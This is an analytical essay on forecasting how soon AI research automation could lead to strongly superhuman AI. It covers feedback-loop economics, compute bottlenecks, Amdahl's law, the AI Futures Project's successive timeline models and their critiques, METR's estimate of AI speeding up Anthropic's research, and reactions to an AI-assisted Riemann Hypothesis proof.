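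No real system can grow to infinity in a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that such growth requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If a company needs three months to train each generation of models, each generation can still bring a bigger improvement than the last, and progress can be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape long before that point. A forecaster needs to know how many doublings happen before the curve flattens.

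The table also assumes that the first doubling happens at today's pace, although the workforce could jump when AI takes over. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day. An AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if an expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's systems. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so the equation with a equal to 1 implies that research would immediately become thousands of times faster. Hardly anyone expects so large a jump, because so many researchers would duplicate each other's work and compete for computers to run experiments. But even a twofold jump in research speed would halve every time in the table.

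Strongly superhuman AI will follow soon after automated research only if four conditions hold. The research workforce must grow at least as fast as ideas get harder to find, AI must take over all the research, experiments must have enough computing power, and progress in AI research must carry over to other fields.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Researchers can estimate a/b from historical data. If software improves at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, a/b equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

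In farming, drug development and computer hardware, it has taken more and more researchers to keep progress at the same pace. That shows that b is above zero, but not whether a/b is above or below 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated this ratio for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes a ratio below 1. If b is 1, each doubling takes 87% as long as the previous one at a ratio of 1.2, and 54% as long at 1.9. At 0.4, the bottom of the widest interval, each doubling takes about one and a half times as long as the previous one.

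Chan and colleagues average the three central estimates to get an a of 1.40 and a b of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months. An a of 1.40 is odd, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, when one would expect some of their work to be duplicated. Setting a to 1 and keeping the ratio of a to b the same delays the tenfold pace to about 23 months.

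The ratio itself may be too high. Companies were rapidly adding computation during the years the data covers, so some apparent software progress may be due to larger training runs. For example, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If companies stopped adding computation, software progress might slow. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who had published in a field.

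Other errors go in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and they treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If no number of ordinary researchers can replace one genius, more capable AI would help more than these estimates imply. Ho and Whitfill write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Their estimates make acceleration plausible but are too uncertain to support any particular speed.

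### Amdahl's law

The earlier example of the researcher illustrates Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits the speed of the whole. If AI does 90% of the research instantly and people still do the other 10%, research can go at most ten times as fast. If people do only 1%, it can go at most a hundred times as fast. AI research includes many kinds of work, so critics expect some of it to stay slow and limit overall progress.

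Kokotajlo and Lifland built this limit into their forecast. They assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Even a fivefold gain may be too high, because by Amdahl's law alone it requires coding to take up about 80% of the work. However, they also expected fast coding to let a company concentrate its computers on its most promising projects.

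People who expect a fast final stretch reply that Amdahl's law applies only while humans still do some of the work, and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) does all of it. This is correct, but it means the difficulty comes earlier, because SAR can't arrive until AI has mastered the last and hardest task. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028.

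Today's autonomous agents may be a poor guide to when strongly superhuman AI will arrive. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers have observed that agents have so far made only the easier improvements. An agent could therefore make many improvements quickly and then stall on the ones that need a new idea.

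Amdahl's law also applies to the algorithms themselves. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts, each using half the computation, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The whole run becomes only 1.98 times more efficient. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while, then stops accelerating unless AI starts to improve the other part too. A year of acceleration would therefore not guarantee a second one. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

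A bottleneck need not be permanent, though. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several linked sectors, where progress in one makes the others more productive. According to Chan and colleagues, this analysis shows that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle overcome the bottlenecks created by tasks that are hard to automate. Nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

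### Computation for experiments

Even a fully automated laboratory needs computers to test its ideas. Economists describe the dependence with a formula in which the pace of research is

(½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and K is the computation available for experiments, both set to 1 today. The number ρ measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is close to zero, the pace is the square root of L × K, as in the earlier example of the researcher and her company, and more labour always helps. If ρ is negative, adding labour eventually stops helping. With a ρ of −0.2, a value that *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes research about 30 times faster. With a ρ of −1, the same supply makes research only twice as fast.

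A 30-fold speed-up might not last. Suppose b is 1 and the computation for experiments stays fixed. After five doublings, the software is 32 times better and ideas are 32 times harder to find, which cancels out the speed-up. The company would have made those five doublings in about six months instead of nearly two years, and from then on its software would improve more slowly than it does today.

The usual reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out. A fixed stock of chips can then run more and more experiments, so K grows along with L. But this works only if the company can keep learning from experiments of the same size. If its experiments have to grow in proportion to its ever larger frontier training runs, efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for both by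 the same factor, and the shortage remains. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed.

Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to much larger ones, which favours the optimists. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that matter most at large scale also take the most computation to find and validate. If that pattern holds, a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would mostly find small improvements. An AI with better research taste could still get more from each experiment, but nobody knows how much more.

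Limited compute seems a more serious obstacle than Amdahl's law, since it would remain after AI had taken over every human task. It is less serious if companies keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more. This feedback loop is slower than one that runs through software alone, because it depends on revenue and factories. It could still keep progress accelerating after the software loop had faded, though over years rather than months.

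Training time is also a constraint. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and a better algorithm doesn't shorten a run if the company uses the savings to train a larger model. Companies can instead keep improving one model after its main training, but it is unclear how much they can gain this way.

### From AI research to other fields

Everything so far concerns skill at AI research, which is only part of being strongly superhuman. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could improve faster and faster at AI research, mathematics and programming while its progress in law or medicine continued at an ordinary pace.

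Differences in feedback make this plausible, since an experiment in biology can be far slower, costlier and noisier than a test of a training algorithm. Existing text probably won't make up for the weaker feedback for long. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028.

People who expect a short gap between automated research and strongly superhuman AI reply that planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them are much the same skills in every field, so an AI that can run a long research project has already learned most of what it needs elsewhere. They also expect automated researchers to find ways for AI to learn from far fewer examples. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this second possibility, suggesting that a system built only to improve benchmark scores might discover how to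 make models that keep learning while people use them, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

The dispute is about how much an AI can learn from existing records and simulations, and how much it can learn only from practice. Some of what a surgeon or diplomat knows is in books, but much of it comes from cases in which someone found out whether a decision was right. The short forecast remains plausible if AI becomes able to learn easily from a few cases. If every field instead requires years of its own data, AI will become strongly superhuman in one field after another.

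Kokotajlo and Lifland were extremely uncertain about this step. Their 80% interval for how long humans alone would take to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to ASI runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years.

### Forecasts of the length

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the long times that humans alone would need by a speed-up that keeps growing, which gives a median of about a year for the whole stretch. The last column below gives a rough version of their calculation, in which the speed-up rises smoothly from its starting value to its final one.

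| Stretch | Human-only time (median) | Speed-up at start and end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years, or zero (15% chance) | 5 and 25 | 4.8 months |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 and 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 250 and 2,000 | 1.9 months |

These times add up to about ten months, but the published dates are thirteen months apart. Those dates come from a simulation with very wide and lopsided ranges.

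The result depends heavily, and about equally, on the speed-ups and the human-only times. If each speed-up were only the square root of its published value, making them 2.2, 5, 16 and 45, the same calculation would give about seven years. A step that would take humans a million years still takes 500 years at 2,000 times the speed, which helps explain why the forecast's upper range extends beyond 2100. The four forecasters at FutureSearch expected the first stretch to take nearly twice as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

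Cunningham and colleagues describe Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy as an early formal model of how AI takes off. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a later analysis by Davidson and Thomas Houlden for the research organisation Forethought, starts when AI has fully automated AI research. It holds computation constant and lets AI labour grow in proportion to the software level. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

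Genewein and colleagues use a growth rate of tenfold per year for effective compute, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain. If a = 1, b = 0.8 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that gain takes 26 months. For it to take only a year, the first doubling would have to take about two months. The 60% estimate therefore depends partly on research speeding up at the moment of automation, or on returns being higher than in that example.

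A thousandfold gain might not be enough for strongly superhuman AI. Davidson and Houlden quote Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold gain could take a company from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, to 30 million thinking 120 times faster. Each of the 30 million would exceed the top human expert by about three times as much as that expert exceeds the median one. That is more than the twofold gap in Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of ASI, but only in research. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

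### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

METR researcher Cunningham and eight economists asked whether AI progress has already reached the point where it would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

They take a/b to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. In Epoch AI's data, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. Progress can therefore keep accelerating on its own only if a gain of 4.5 points more than doubles the company's research effort, which requires each point to increase effort by roughly 15%.

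The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff at one stage reported that AI made them four times as productive. That figure is probably too high, but even a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point, well below the threshold. A twofold gain works out to 4%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be strengthening.

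The conclusion depends on the assumed value of a/b. If it were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the generous estimate of 9% would already exceed it. An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests the agents had become far more useful to its researchers.

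Anthropic's October polls, in which reported productivity had doubled since Claude Mythos 5, allow a cruder check on newer models. If the newer model scored five points higher, which is only a guess, productivity would have risen 15% per point, right at the threshold. Even if the polls are right, taking the square root to account for limited computation, as in the earlier example, lowers the figure to 7%.

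Chan and colleagues likewise write that AI's productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite an earlier version of the Cunningham paper for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. Both groups want companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. Outsiders could then use those figures to estimate the return on research effort and how better models affect it, instead of inferring both from headcounts and surveys.

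## Forecasting models that combine distance, rate and feedback

A forecaster who wants a single date has to combine the distance left to cover, the rate of progress and an allowance for AI speeding up its own development. The AI Futures Project has done this repeatedly since April 2025. Its forecasts for when coding will be automated shifted later by years during 2025, then earlier by years during 2026. Because the project has published its inputs and several of its mistakes, outsiders can trace which inputs caused these shifts.

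### The model behind *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder in two ways. One was the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which adds up the months needed to fix each shortcoming. The other, time-horizon extension, has four steps:

1. Start from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025.
2. Count the doublings to the required horizon. The first takes 4.5 months. In 45% of Lifland's simulations and 40% of Jurkovic's, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
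3. Add about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies' internal models are ahead of public ones.
4. Shorten the result to allow for AI's help with research along the way.

These were the median years for a superhuman coder, with 80% ranges:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
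| Time horizons, revised May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | None | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | None | None |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's overall median was later than the median of either of his April models because he expected the models to contain errors he hadn't found, and thought correcting those errors would probably make the date later.

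The dates in the *AI 2027* scenario did not come from these models. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The timelines model came late in the project and mostly served to explain the team's reasoning, since moving the story by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave the same account at publication. By then Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028, and other team members had later medians. The post suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

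### titotal's critique

In mid-2025 a critic who writes as titotal reviewed the model's equations and code. The main objection was to the curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. That curve reaches an infinite horizon after ten times the first doubling time, or 45 months in this model, so the forecast date depends very little on how capable today's systems are.

The table reproduces the effect by changing only the starting horizon. It uses Lifland's central requirement of ten working years and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and it leaves out AI's help with research.

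| Starting 80% horizon | Steady doublings | Doublings that shorten by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (the real figure) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 minute | 91 months | 40 months |
| 1 second | 117 months | 42 months |

If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed only one-second tasks, 900 times shorter than those it could actually do, the forecast would have been five months later if each doubling of task length takes less time than the last, and nearly four years later if every doubling takes the same time.

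How quickly the doublings shorten matters far more. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the 37 months become 51, and if each takes 15% less, they become 28. Lifland and Jurkovic gave ranges for most of their inputs but fixed this one at 10%. titotal argued that no data supported the choice of curve, and that quite different curves would fit METR's past horizons about as well but give very different forecasts.

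Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the critique had found real mistakes, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They accepted that a graph they had circulated did not represent a typical run of the model, and dropped one of their arguments that successive doublings would get shorter. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that the RE-Bench problems perhaps didn't belong in the model.

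They maintained their main point, that a sensible forecast has to allow for doubling times that get shorter, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks should be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Without any such effect, they would consider superhuman coders by the end of 2027 much less likely, but would still give it more than 10%. They also thought that a flawed model with its guesses written down was better than no model.

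Some readers answered that anyone who picks both the curve and its parameters by intuition might as well draw the graph by hand. That goes a little too far, because building the model did change its authors' minds. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 largely in response to it. But titotal was right that the model is only weakly tied to the data. Although the argument that horizons must eventually become infinite may well be sound, a forecaster can't use it to work out when doubling times start to shorten or by how much, and the forecast date depends on both.

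### The replacement: three stages

The group replaced this model in December 2025. The new version (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025) simulates how a leading company's effective compute grows and estimates how much of it each milestone requires. It covers the path from today's systems to strongly superhuman AI in three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The model starts from a guess at the time horizon such a system would need, extrapolates METR's trend to that horizon, and converts the result into a requirement for effective compute. Using compute instead of calendar time lets the model account for changes in the speed of progress. If chip production slows, the company reaches the same requirement later, and if AI speeds up research, it gets there sooner.

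The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but AI still needs better research taste, which lets the company learn more from each experiment. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, if that taste improves quickly, or if fast coding speeds up research a great deal despite limited computing power. The last of these is very uncertain. The model's 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from a factor of 2 to about 200.

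In the third stage AI does all the research, and the feedback discussed in the previous section takes over. If only taste improved and the company added no chips, each doubling of AI's research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, though doublings would get faster in 38% of the simulations. In the other 62%, progress still continues because the company keeps buying chips. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that ASI follows the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

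### Why the dates moved later

With Lifland's median inputs and shortening doublings, the old time-horizon model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder. The new one gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five years as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Smaller gains from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
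| Slower growth in the company's computation and staff | 1 year |
| Computation for experiments added as an input | 1 year |

The two-year item has two parts. The old model did not account for ideas getting harder to find. In that model, if AI doubled research output and held it there, software would improve twice as fast forever. This assumption was unintentional, and it contradicts the literature on the economics of innovation.

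The other part is how AI's usefulness grows between today and the superhuman coder. If AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast now and 8.5 times as fast at the end, interpolating the gain above 1, as the authors intended, gives 1.87 at the halfway point. Their code interpolated the full multiplier instead, which gives 3.06. According to Lifland and Jurkovic's later note, this bug alone made the median about nine months too early. The authors also now think the growth path they had intended was too optimistic.

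The authors say these modelling changes moved their views more than any new evidence about AI did. That supports titotal's broader complaint, though not the point titotal pressed hardest, since the new model's central case still assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last. A five-year change in the forecast without any change in the world also gives a rough idea of how much error to expect from models like this one.

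Both forecasters adjusted the model's output. Lifland's simulations put full coding automation in late 2030, and he moved that to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range, with a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it would still not exist in 2050. His intuition differed from the model, putting the Automated Coder less than five years away, but he thought his intuition was probably wrong.

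### April and August 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time and, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, cut the 80% horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one.

A rough calculation suggests that the new rate mattered about twice as much as the new target. Late 2029 was about 43 months away. Shortening every doubling from 5.5 months to 4 reduces that to 31 months, 12 fewer. Cutting the target by a factor of three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months. Together these come close to the actual change of a year and a half, though the calculation assumes steady doublings and Kokotajlo doesn't.

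The authors still weren't sure that any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of setting the requirement for one. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

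Since an engineer without AI has an uplift of 1, the benefit from AI is uplift minus 1. The authors assume that this benefit doubles at a steady pace. If U₀ is today's uplift, U* the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives and T the doubling time, then

time left = log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)) × T

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The benefit, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. In the table, one input changes at a time.

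| Changed input | Reason for the alternative | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 4 | Average in Anthropic's April survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | Anthropic's surveys, adjusted for Claude Mythos Preview being ahead of trend | November 2027 |
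| Target of 32 | The full model's median | September 2028 |

The target has become a minor source of error. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast, whereas the plausible time horizons ranged from 16 hours to 1,200 years. Most of the uncertainty is now about how useful AI already is. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 but thought this too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in its study. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4. Kokotajlo chose 2 after weighing these and other estimates.

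The doubling time comes largely from the same surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the benefit (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months before any adjustment. Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless it was growing. That is right if staff always report, say, three times the real benefit, but not if they become more enthusiastic as the tools improve or if everyone around them starts reporting bigger numbers.

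All three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates, which the authors called a "somewhat encouraging sign". Their overall forecasts barely changed. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was now November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Halstead's median was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with his range extending to 2070. These dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

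### Several methods, one body of evidence

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Its estimates imply that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. In the update of 10 November, Lifland and colleagues responded by forecasting SAR in several ways at once:

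| Method | What it extrapolates | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Shares of Anthropic's research at each level | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra point on productivity | July or December 2027 |
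| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop assumed to be strong enough | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model | Simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November | February 2027 |

The research-taste method is the simplest form of distance over rate. It takes the gap between AI's research taste and that of the best human researcher, and assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating. The earlier date comes in two versions, one using single values for the inputs and the other a range, and they differ by only two months. The strongest part of the argument is that the method still gives 2027 under this cautious assumption. Its weakness is the starting point, since no benchmark measures research taste directly.

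The extrapolation of labour uplift gives the latest date even though it uses the data most favourable to AI. The authors think a steady exponential may be too slow, because AI's help should speed up the growth itself, but they also think self-reports may be too high. To illustrate how high, Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made each Anthropic researcher seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computation for experiments, to losing frontier AI. He derives an uplift of only 1.3 from OpenAI's survey of its researchers, but he describes that survey as comparing frontier AI with the older model GPT-5.2, so his figure excludes GPT-5.2's contribution.

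Forecasters using the automation-level method can't extrapolate from the share of research that is fully autonomous, because Anthropic rated none of its research that way in either February or August. To get a date for SAR from this data, they have to assume that work at the lower levels of automation moves up in some regular way.

The uplift-per-point method gives December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate, and July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. Counterintuitively, assuming AI was less useful in the past leads to an earlier date, because the same speed-up must then have happened in less time. Extrapolating such a steep curve from a few models is risky, since one misjudged early value changes both the slope and how fast the slope is growing.

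### Filtering the full model

The full model runs many simulations with different inputs. The November forecast uses only those in which AI was accelerating progress as much as METR's estimates implied. The median arrival date for SAR in these simulations was February 2027, three months after publication.

The remaining simulations give such early dates because they share some unusual features. In the typical one, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher at the company in September 2026, and the model then adds further acceleration from automation. That level of research taste is hard to reconcile with evidence from the same month as the update, when METR found that none of the evaluations its models designed were useful. A median researcher at a leading company could presumably design a useful one.

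The model also links its inputs, so simulations in which coding improves quickly tend to be those in which research taste does too. Selecting simulations with fast progress today therefore also selects for fast progress later. The link is reasonable, but METR's data can't confirm it, and the early date partly depends on it.

Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, moved the dates later. With both conditions, the gain above 1 grows from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, doubling about every 3.3 months. If the gain had been only 0.05 in May, it would have had to double every 1.6 months to reach 0.7. Many simulations that meet the first condition grow this fast, and the second condition excludes them.

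The forecast depends on two very uncertain estimates, six months apart. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen only 1.3 times. In that case AI's contribution in November would be about 1.2, no higher than the forecast's figure for May, and there would be no sign of a sharp rise over the summer. The 1.7 also depends on METR's estimate of AI's share, 80%, and Rodriguez points out that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

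### Why the August model was surprised

Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong inputs and flaws in the model's structure but reached no firm conclusion, and they call their analysis highly preliminary. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by systems that fall just short of an Automated Coder.

The model's history makes that a plausible explanation. The December 2025 update sharply reduced the expected benefit from AI before full automation, which accounted for two of the five years by which the forecast dates moved. Part of that reduction corrected a bug and part corrected an error in the economics, but the rest was a judgement that partly automated coding would help less than previously thought. If METR is right, that judgement was too pessimistic. Kokotajlo had also thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two, as companies ran out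 of room to expand reinforcement learning, but the trends hadn't slowed by November.

If Tadepalli's explanation is right, the model is less mistaken. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation but not in computation for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. He calculates that doubling experiment computation relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 even if AI became no more useful. If this came on top of the other causes METR allows for, AI's contribution would fall from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.4. His point about Google DeepMind also suggests a smaller contribution, since the company caught up with its rivals during 2026, which would have been difficult if the best internal models gave their owners a decisive advantage in research.

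A 1.4-fold acceleration would be less surprising. But the extra computers may be partly an effect of AI, because a company buys them to make use of faster researchers. And if Anthropic keeps adding computers, its models will improve faster whatever the cause. Tadepalli's argument weakens the case for runaway feedback more than it weakens the research-taste extrapolation, which assumes only that the recent pace continues.

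### How far the forecasters moved

The table gives the two lead forecasters' medians over nineteen months. They changed milestones along the way, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (Automated Coder) | Mid-2032 (Automated Coder) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Automated Coder) | Mid-2030 (Automated Coder) |
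| August 2026 | November 2027 (Automated Coder) | January 2030 (Automated Coder) |
| November 2026 | 2027 (SAR) | 2027 (SAR) |

The last step is larger than the change in dates because SAR is a harder milestone than automated coding. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. In eleven months, Lifland went from expecting automated coding in 2032 to expecting automated research in 2027.

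The group's probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They depend on one more assumption, because the model simulates skill at AI research and converts it into general ability by a method that its authors describe as very rough. Tadepalli considers this conversion the real point of disagreement. The wide spread in TED-AI probabilities among authors who agree about SAR suggests that they find the conversion hard too.

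Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He agrees with the direction of the update but asks why it took METR's report to prompt it, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration for months. The criticism seems fair. METR's report was better evidence than the companies' statements because METR had less reason to exaggerate, but it looks like the authors could have made some of the November update earlier.

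### What drives the answer

In the versions built on time horizons, assumptions about how growth will change mattered more than the measured state of today's AI. In Kokotajlo's experiments with the December 2025 model, the Automated Coder arrived in 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, and in 2034 if the doubling time stayed constant and nothing else changed. Reducing the constant doubling time to about four months removed most of that delay, giving 2030. A forecaster who is unsure of both the doubling time and whether it will shrink therefore can't narrow the date to within a few years. In the August uplift calculation, the largest uncertainty was instead how useful AI already is.

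By November the question was whether the past year's acceleration would continue, fade or grow. The simple extrapolations that reach 2027 assume that it continues, while the full model's February date depends on it growing. If the acceleration was temporary, the older, slower trends become relevant again, as do the dates around 2030 that Lifland held until August.

Much of the agreement between methods on 2027 comes from shared data, which makes it weaker evidence for that date. In August, the three methods differed only in how they set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. The same simulation of chips, staff and automation then turned each requirement into a date, so an error in the simulation would have moved all three dates together. In November, the research-taste method and the filtered model both used METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. The labour method used Anthropic's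 staff reports, which METR had also considered when attributing the acceleration to AI. Claude rated the automation levels, which also came from Anthropic.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n estimates each have a typical error of σ and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Suppose each of six methods is typically wrong by a year. Their average would be wrong by about five months if their errors were independent, but by about eleven if the errors had a correlation of 0.8, which is hardly better than a single method. Nobody has measured the correlation, but a high value seems more plausible than a low one for methods that rely on one company, one year and the same few forecasters' judgement.

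The overlap is only partial, because a staff poll and a benchmark can go wrong for different reasons. If the polls had shown no gain, the group would have had much less reason to think that AI was driving the acceleration. Another method is to compare actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the step from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. This method uses data from many companies and gives later dates than most of the November ones.

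Evidence from other laboratories would be the best check, and so far it is less dramatic. Tadepalli writes that Google DeepMind's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic, and Naam's figures from the same two companies show agents that are reliable only on short tasks. Outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic is well ahead in using AI for research or the methods that rely on its data share an upward bias. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who is among the most alarmed forecasters, told readers that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

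## Arguing from a proof of concept to a short completion window

Some people argue, without extrapolating a trend, that strongly superhuman AI must be close because AI has just done something that seemed to require extraordinary intelligence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Soon afterwards Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", which Common Dreams took as a reaction to the proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, compared the announcement to a company reporting a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at 15% is no use for a bomb, but reaching that level takes most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade.

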